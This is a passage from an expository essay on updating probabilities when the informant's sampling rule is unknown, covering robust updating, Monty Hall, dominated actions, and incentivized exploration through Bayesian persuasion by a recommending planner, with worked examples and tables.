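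Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining an opponent who chooses the link between address and disease. If the opponent has to choose before the patient arrives, the doctor's safest policy is to ignore the address. If the opponent can wait to see where the patient lives, the safest policy is to toss a coin. The link between address and disease in a city doesn't change in response to each new patient, so the first game is the better model for the doctor. It also suits a player with settled habits. But ignoring new information doesn't always work. A Monty Hall contestant who did so would still give a probability of 1/3 to the car being behind the door that was opened to reveal a goat.

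De Cooman and Zaffalon reply that a wide range follows logically from not knowing how the data went missing. Narrowing it requires learning more about that process. New information will refine the earlier conclusion without contradicting it, whereas a precise answer based on a guess may turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason to publish the range, but it is less help to a doctor who has to treat the patient today.

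Zaffalon and Miranda call the conservative rule the most pessimistic approach and say its inferences can be much too weak. As a compromise, they apply it only to missing facts that are not known to be missing at random. They consider a system that estimates the probability of lung cancer from seven yes-or-no facts about a patient, five of which are missing. Under the conservative rule, the system must consider all 32 ways of filling them in. If the analyst knows that three of the facts are missing at random, the system can leave those three out, as in ordinary updating, and only four combinations remain. If the analyst can also rule out two of those, the range of probabilities comes from the remaining two and may be much narrower.

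### Preparing for the worst rule

Some observers need a single set of probabilities but have no basis for a prior over sampling rules. *Robust Probability Updating*, by van Ommen and colleagues, finds such a set by treating the update as a game. Chance picks an outcome and shows it to a quizmaster, who sends a true but incomplete message about it. The contestant sees only the message and states a probability for each outcome. A scoring rule penalises the contestant according to how far these probabilities are from the truth. The quizmaster tries to maximise the average penalty, and the contestant tries to minimise it.

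The contestant's best strategy in this game guarantees that the average penalty will not exceed a fixed amount, whatever rule the informant follows. Any other strategy risks a larger average penalty. The method doesn't assume that informants want to be unhelpful, and real ones rarely do.

In Monty Hall, the best strategy is to give probability 1/3 to the contestant's own door and 2/3 to the other closed door. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared errors over the three doors. If the car is behind the contestant's own door, the errors are both 2/3 and the penalty is 8/9. If it is behind the other closed door, the errors are both 1/3 and the penalty is 2/9. These penalties are the same whichever door the host opens, so the average penalty is 4/9 whatever his habits. The table compares this strategy with three others.

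| Contestant's probabilities | Host opens door 3 only when he must (*q* = 0) | Host tosses a coin (*q* = 1/2) | Host opens door 3 whenever he can (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct for a host with *q* = 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Correct for the actual host | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

A contestant who guesses *q* = 0 does well if the guess is right and very badly if the host has the opposite habit. The last row shows that the coin-tossing host is the hardest to predict, even for someone who knows his rule. The safest answer is the one that would be correct if the host tossed a coin.

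In the die roll where the informant says either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", suppose the penalty is the logarithm of 1 over the probability given to the true result. The safest answer to "1 to 4" is then 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. The number 3 gets 1/6 after either message, so the informant can't change the penalty by switching messages when the result is a 3. Each outcome has to get the same probability after every message that includes it, which is the coarsening at random condition with messages and outcomes swapped.

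The safest answer can depend on the scoring rule, which is awkward for a probability. Suppose a car is behind one of four doors, with probability 1/3 each for doors 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for doors 3 and 4. The contestant has picked door 2, and the host opens either door 1 or both doors 3 and 4. If he opens doors 3 and 4, the safest probability for door 2 is 1/3 under logarithmic scoring and about 0.38 under squared error. *Robust Probability Updating* proves when this can't happen, at least for scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike. Two such cases are when every message leaves at most two outcomes open, as in Monty Hall, and when every message rules out exactly one outcome.

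A Bayesian may find it too pessimistic to plan for the worst informant. Van Ommen and colleagues reply that their method amounts to recommending a particular prior over the informant's rules, one that Bayesians might well choose themselves in simple cases. In Monty Hall, for example, a prior for *q* with an average of 1/2 also gives 2/3. In the casino, the hardest player to read is the loyal one, whose choices carry no information about A, so the safest answer after a return is 0.5. If the player is really a win-chaser, that answer has an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.32 for an observer who knows the rule. Van Ommen and colleagues leave open how much a cautious observer loses in general when the informant isn't hostile.

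### Choosing without a posterior

Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, argue that in some situations people have no well-defined posterior. They study platforms, such as navigation apps, that learn from a series of users, each of whom chooses once and cares only about their own result. In one example, the first option always pays 1/2. The second pays a fixed amount, drawn once uniformly between 0 and 1, that nobody knows until someone tries it. Both options are worth 1/2 on average to the first user, who could choose either. The second user then has to interpret a message that depends on the first user's choice, but the problem doesn't specify how likely the first user was to choose each option. Private information causes the same difficulty, because a driver who ignored the app's advice may have heard a traffic report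 that later drivers don't know about.

A Bayesian could give each way of breaking the tie a probability of 1/2, as the observer did with the loyal player and the win-chaser. Chakarov and colleagues are right that the shared description of the problem doesn't supply this number. Two sensible users could pick different numbers, and the platform couldn't predict which. So their argument is stronger against models in which everyone has the same prior than against an individual who is willing to guess.

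One proposal is to assume only that people avoid *dominated* actions. To find these, a user considers every situation that fits what they know, including every prior they consider possible and every reasonable way earlier users might have behaved. An action is dominated if some other action has at least as high an expected payoff in all these situations and a higher one in at least one.

This can determine a choice without a posterior. In the example with the tie, suppose users know that the platform tells the second user the second option's payoff if the first user tried it, and otherwise sends a random number between 1/2 and 1. The second user receives the number 0.7. Either the second option pays 0.7, or nobody has tried it and it is still worth 1/2 on average. The second option is better than the first in one case and equally good in the other, so the first option is dominated. The second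 user tries the second option, and the platform then knows both payoffs.

The same test removes the indecision in Monty Hall, where sticking is dominated if the host has to open a door. In the casino, neither A nor B is dominated if the observer knows nothing about the player, but B is dominated if the observer knows that the player is at least as likely to return after a win as after a loss.

But the assumption can leave so many actions open that users never learn which option is best. Chakarov and colleagues give an example with three options and two possible priors. Under one prior, the first option pays 0 and the second pays 0.5. The other prior swaps these payoffs. Under both priors, the third option pays either 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. Suppose it pays 0.25. One of the other options pays 0.5, but either might pay 0, so the third option is not dominated. Every user can reasonably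 choose it, and no message from the platform can rule this out, because nobody has tried either of the other options to find out which one pays 0.5.

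## Choosing a sampling rule to influence what others believe

The observer across the casino had to interpret a sampling rule that somebody else had chosen. Whoever chooses the rule can anticipate how others will interpret it, and pick one that will lead them to act in a certain way. Economists and computer scientists call an important case of this *incentivized exploration*.

A navigation app's operators learn how long a new road takes only when drivers use it. Each driver wants the fastest route today and would rather let others test the road, so drivers may never try a road that looks slightly slow at first, even if it is the fastest. The operators can't order anyone to take it, but they know what earlier drivers found, and a new driver doesn't.

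A planner could pay drivers to test a road, but payments affect who takes part. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, point out that payment for joining a medical trial may appeal more to poorer patients, so the results would describe a selected group. They therefore study what a planner can achieve with information alone.

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) presents the basic model. People arrive one at a time, and each makes a single choice. A planner sees all earlier choices and payoffs and recommends an option to each person. Each person knows the planner's rule and their own place in the queue, but sees only their own recommendation. Many possible histories could have led to that recommendation, and the planner's rule determines how much weight each history gets.

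### Persuading the second person

Chakarov and colleagues use an example with two options. Option 1's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Option 2's payoff is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each option pays everyone the same amount, so a single try reveals its payoff. Option 1 has an expected payoff of 0.5 and option 2 has 0.4, so the first person takes option 1, and the planner sees what it paid.

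The second person knows that the first took option 1, but not its payoff. Suppose the planner recommends option 2 only if option 1's payoff was below some cutoff. On getting that recommendation, the second person can infer that option 1's payoff is below the cutoff, so its average is half the cutoff. Option 2's expected payoff is still 0.4, because nobody has tried it.

| The planner recommends option 2 if option 1 paid | How often this happens | Average payoff of option 1, given the advice | Does the second person follow it? |
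|---|---|---|---|
| less than 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 | Yes |
| less than 0.8 | 80% | 0.4 | Just, because the options tie |
| any amount | 100% | 0.5 | No |

With a cutoff of 0.8, half of the people who hear "take option 2" would do better on average with option 1, because it paid between 0.4 and 0.8, and they would refuse the advice if they knew this. But people get the same advice when option 1 paid less than 0.4, and they can't tell which case they are in. If the planner recommends option 2 whatever option 1 paid, the advice carries no information, and the second person goes back to comparing an average of 0.5 for option 1 with 0.4 for option 2.

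Chakarov and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.799. Option 1 is then worth 0.3995 given the advice, 0.0005 less than option 2, so the planner doesn't have to rely on people following the advice when the options tie.

### The condition for good advice

A planner's rule is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if following the advice is always best, given that the planner offered it. Formally, for each person *t*, each option *a* that the planner might recommend to them, and each other option *b*,

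E[payoff of *a* − payoff of *b* | *t* hears "take *a*", and everyone before *t* followed their advice] ≥ 0,

where E is the average under the person's beliefs. Mansour and colleagues stress that it isn't enough for the advice to beat the choice people would have made without it. Someone who hears "take option 3" might conclude that option 2 must be good, and take that instead. The condition rules this out.

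With two options, the planner only has to check that a recommendation of option 2, the one that looks worse at first, is worth following. Before any advice, option 1 is ahead on average. So if option 2 is ahead on average when the planner recommends it, option 1 must be ahead on average when the planner recommends option 1. Otherwise the average over both cases would not favour option 1.

The planner also gains nothing by explaining the advice. Suppose ten of the planner's detailed messages would each lead a person to choose option 2. The planner can replace all ten with "take option 2". The person's belief is then a weighted average of the beliefs the ten messages would have produced. Option 2 is best under each of those beliefs, so it is also best under their average. Real people may still want reasons, but the ideal reasoners in this model don't need them.

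### The third person

Suppose the cutoff was 0.8. The planner now recommends option 2 to the third person if it has paid 1 or is still untried, and otherwise recommends option 1. In 1,000 separate queues, each with fresh payoffs, the second person tries option 2 in 800, and it pays 1 in 320 of those and 0 in 480. In the other 200, option 1 paid more than 0.8, so option 2 is still untried.

The third person therefore hears "take option 2" in 520 queues. In 320 of them, option 2 is sure to pay 1 and option 1 pays 0.4 on average, so they gain 0.6 by taking option 2. In the other 200, option 1 pays 0.9 on average and option 2 is worth 0.4, so they lose 0.5. The average gain is (320 × 0.6 − 200 × 0.5)/520, or about 0.18. Chakarov and colleagues get 0.1758 with their cutoff of 0.799.

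So the third person accepts a bad gamble that the second person would have refused. When the planner recommends option 2, the third person thinks it has probably already succeeded, and this belief makes up for the 38% chance that they are the one testing it. If the planner recommends option 1, the third person knows that option 2 paid 0, so they follow that advice too. From the fourth person on, the planner knows both payoffs and recommends the better one.

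### Showing everyone the record

The planner could instead publish every choice and payoff. People's beliefs would then no longer depend on the planner's rule, just as the observer in the casino could ignore the player's habits after seeing every payout. But the planner would lose all influence, and people would choose *greedily*, taking whichever option has the highest posterior average.

In the example, the second person would try option 2 only if option 1 had paid less than 0.4. In the other 60% of queues nobody would try option 2, although it would have given a payoff of 1 in 40% of those queues. The table compares average payoffs under this policy with those under the advice policy that uses a cutoff of 0.8.

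| Place in the queue | Published record | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 4 and later | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The second and third people do worse with advice than with a published record, so that later people can do better. Mansour and colleagues describe incentive compatibility as a kind of fairness, because nobody does worse on average than by ignoring the planner. That is true here, but the second person does no better either, and would have gained 0.08 from seeing the record. By the fifth person, total payoff is higher with advice than with a published record.

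Greedy choice fails in general. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that greedy people never try option 2 is at least the initial gap between the two averages, here 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Slivkins (2024) gives a short proof in *Exploration and Persuasion* and credits the result to Mark Sellke.

Let Z be the average advantage of option 1, given everything people have seen so far, which starts at 0.1. Suppose we measure Z in each queue just before somebody first tries option 2, or at the end if nobody does. Since posteriors must average to the prior, these values average 0.1 over all queues. But a greedy person tries option 2 only when Z is zero or negative, so the queues in which nobody tries it must bring the average up to 0.1. Z can never be more than 1, so they must make up at least 10% of all queues.

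In the example, Z averages −0.2 in the 40% of queues where the second person tries option 2, and 0.3 in the other 60%, which gives 0.1 overall. The true chance of never trying option 2 is six times the lower bound because Z is far below 1 in most of the queues where people stay with option 1. (If people's tastes differ enough, greedy choice can work well, since some of them will prefer each option for their own reasons.)

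### Hiding exploration among good advice

Exact cutoffs are hard to calculate when payoffs are noisy or there are many options. Mansour and colleagues developed a simpler method, which Slivkins calls *hidden exploration*. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the planner explores by recommending whatever would be useful to test. Otherwise, the planner recommends the option with the highest posterior average. A person told to take option 2 doesn't know whether the planner is exploring, but if ε is small enough, the advice is probably in their interest.

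Let G be the average advantage of option 2 over option 1, given the planner's data, and let g be the average of G with negative values counted as zero. By Slivkins's lemma, the advice is incentive-compatible if ε is at most g/3. In the example, after the first person's choice, G is 0.4 minus whatever option 1 paid. G is positive 40% of the time and averages 0.2 when it is, so g is 0.08. The planner can explore with probability up to 0.027, or about one person in 37.

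The proof has four steps.

1. As shown above, the planner has to check only the advice to take option 2.
2. The advice depends only on the planner's data and on coin tosses unrelated to the payoffs. The person's expected gain from following it is therefore the average of G over the cases in which they hear it.
3. When exploiting, the planner recommends option 2 exactly when G is positive, which adds (1 − ε)g to the total. The worst way to explore is to recommend option 2 only when G is negative. Let *l* be the average size of the negative part of G, so that this subtracts ε*l*.
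4. G averages −*d*, where *d* is the initial gap in favour of option 1, so *l* = g + *d*. The total is at least zero if (1 − ε)g ≥ ε(g + *d*), which means ε ≤ g/(2g + *d*). Payoffs between 0 and 1 keep 2g + *d* below 3, so g/3 is always small enough.

The division by 3 makes the rule easy to state but very cautious. In the example, the limit from step 4 is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If exploring always means recommending option 2, not just when it is a bad idea, the limit rises to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

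Even then, the second person tries option 2 only 67% of the time, compared with 80% under the cutoff rule. The cutoff rule does better because it never recommends option 2 when option 1 paid most, which is when recommending it would do most to make the advice unattractive. The choice of rule matters more when option 2 looks worse. Chakarov and colleagues also consider a version in which option 2 pays 1 with probability only 0.1. If option 1 paid 0.1 or more, the planner can recommend option 2 at random with a probability of at most 1/81, so the second person tries it about 11% of the time overall. A cutoff of 0.2 would nearly double that.

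Step 2 would fail if the planner explored using information that was missing from the data behind G. Hearing the advice would then be evidence about that information, as the choice of a two-toss experiment was evidence about the hidden pilot toss.

The planner can repeat the method with one person after another. Everyone in an initial group takes option 1. With probability ε, each later person gets a recommendation from any learning algorithm the planner chooses. Otherwise, the planner recommends the best option according to the data from the initial group and the exploration rounds. The value of g can't fall as these data accumulate, because more information never makes it harder to spot the cases in which option 2 is better. So a value of ε that is safe at the start stays safe.

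The combined method slows learning. An algorithm's *regret* is how much less people earn in total than if everyone had taken the best option. Slivkins shows that, averaged over the prior, the combined method's regret is at most the size of the initial group plus 1/ε times the algorithm's regret over the exploration rounds. With ε at about 0.027, that multiplier is 37.5. Mansour and colleagues give an algorithm whose extra regret doesn't grow with the number of people, although it can be very large if option 2 looks bad enough at first.

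### The limits of persuasion

A single round of this problem is an example of *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way and commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts. The receiver knows the rule and updates correctly on whatever the sender reports. Slivkins's examples include a prosecutor deciding which evidence to seek in order to convince a judge, and a school designing its grades with employers in mind.

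The sender can't push the receiver's beliefs in one direction on average, because the possible posteriors have to average to the prior. With a cutoff of 0.8, the second person values option 1 at 0.4 in 80% of queues and at 0.9 in the other 20%, which averages to the prior mean of 0.5. The planner can lower the second person's estimate in most queues only by raising it by a larger amount in the rest.

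This constraint limits how often anyone can persuade the second person. Slivkins solves a case in which option 1 has only two possible payoffs. Suppose that these are 0 and 1, with equal probability, and that option 2 is still worth 0.4. Let *p* be the probability that the planner recommends option 2. Option 1 must then be worth at most 0.4 given that advice, and it can't be worth more than 1 given the opposite advice. Since the two values have to average to 0.5,

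0.4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5, so *p* ≤ 5/6.

The planner can reach this limit by recommending option 2 whenever option 1 paid 0, and two-thirds of the time when it paid 1. Over 600 queues, the planner recommends option 2 in the 300 where option 1 paid 0 and in 200 of the 300 where it paid 1. When option 2 is recommended, option 1 therefore pays 1 with probability 200/500 = 0.4, so the two options tie. If people break ties against the planner, the planner can get as close to 5/6 as they like but not reach it. A planner who published the first payoff would persuade only half of the people.

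In the original example, where option 1's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1, the same inequality gives the same limit of 5/6. But the planner could reach that limit only if option 1's payoff were exactly 1 whenever the planner recommended it, so the best the planner can do is 80%.

In the case with two payoffs, Slivkins shows that some reporting rule can produce any pair of beliefs that averages to the prior. But the facts must be able to support those beliefs. Suppose option 1 pays between 0.45 and 1. Even its lowest payoff beats option 2's average of 0.4, so nothing the planner could learn about option 1 would make option 2 look better. No advice will ever get anyone to try option 2, although it might pay 1.

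Slivkins calls the requirement that some possible data favour option 2 the "fighting chance" assumption, and proves that it is necessary and sufficient for hidden exploration to work. The assumption may hold for some people and not others, depending on their preferences. According to *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019), it can be impossible to get some types of people to take some options, however much time the planner has.

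### Do people know and trust the rule?

The planner in the example needs to commit to the cutoff. Once the second person believes the cutoff is 0.8, a planner who cares only about testing option 2 would want to recommend it in the remaining 20% of queues too. The second person couldn't detect this from their own payoff, since option 2 fails 60% of the time anyway. But someone who suspects it will value option 1 at 0.5 and refuse the advice. Mansour and colleagues assume that people trust the planner to follow the announced rule, and that they either trust that the rule is incentive-compatible or can check this themselves or through a third party. Neither assumption automatically holds for a company that keeps its recommendation algorithm secret.

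People must also care only about their average payoff. At a cutoff of 0.8 the options tie on average, but option 2 pays all or nothing, so anyone who dislikes risk will refuse it. Slivkins adds that people may resent being chosen for an experiment, or reject advice that comes without evidence. A planner can show each person part of the record so they have some evidence to judge for themselves.

The assumption that everyone shares the planner's prior is easier to relax. Suppose people disagree about option 2's chance of paying 1, but all put it between 0.3 and 0.5. If the planner lowers the second person's cutoff to 0.6, someone advised to take option 2 will expect option 1 to pay 0.3, so even the most pessimistic person will follow the advice. The third person should then test option 2 only if option 1 paid less than about 0.88, and the fourth can test it whenever it is still untried. The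 planner needs one more person than before, but doesn't have to know anyone's exact beliefs. Mansour and colleagues' algorithm similarly needs only limited knowledge of the prior, and people can disagree as long as their beliefs are compatible with that knowledge.

Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, go further and assume the planner knows nothing about people's beliefs. They use algorithms with low *swap regret*, which means that switching all the rounds in which the algorithm recommended option *a* to some other option would hardly improve the total payoff. Someone who is equally likely to be in any of those rounds therefore has little to gain by switching, whatever they believe about the payoffs.

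The argument works only if people are unsure of their place in the queue. The second person in the example knows that if anyone tests option 2, it will be them, but someone who could be anywhere among a thousand customers probably isn't the one testing it. Ramalingam and colleagues think this is a mild requirement, since even a person who knows they are roughly the 113,000th customer is unlikely to know their exact position. Each person must also think that every option has a real chance of being the best, and that payoffs change slowly if they change at all.

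Their guarantee is only approximate, because a person might still gain slightly by ignoring the advice. Whether that matters depends on how people treat small differences. Chakarov and colleagues describe a case in which option 1 gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and option 2 always gives a reward close to 0.5. People who ignore small differences could all take option 2 forever, and no message could change this, as in their example with three options.

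A planner may not be necessary. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) finds that self-interested people who learn alongside one another can keep exploring together if each controls what information the others get. The result assumes that people can verify one another's observations, so nobody can lie about what they found.

Private information makes the planner's task harder. Suppose each person in the example has a 50% chance of having seen the whole record. If the planner knows who has seen it, the planner can recommend to those people the option they would have chosen anyway and explore with the others. If the planner doesn't know, and option 1 paid more than 0.4, anyone who has seen the record will refuse advice to take option 2. Chakarov and colleagues show that a planner who gives only advice that every possible recipient would follow never tests option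 2 in those cases.

But the planner can accept some refusals and keep recommending option 2 until someone who hasn't seen the record takes it. Half of the people who arrive haven't seen it, so on average this doesn't take long. If everyone has seen the record, nobody will test option 2 once option 1 has paid more than 0.4, whatever the planner tells them.
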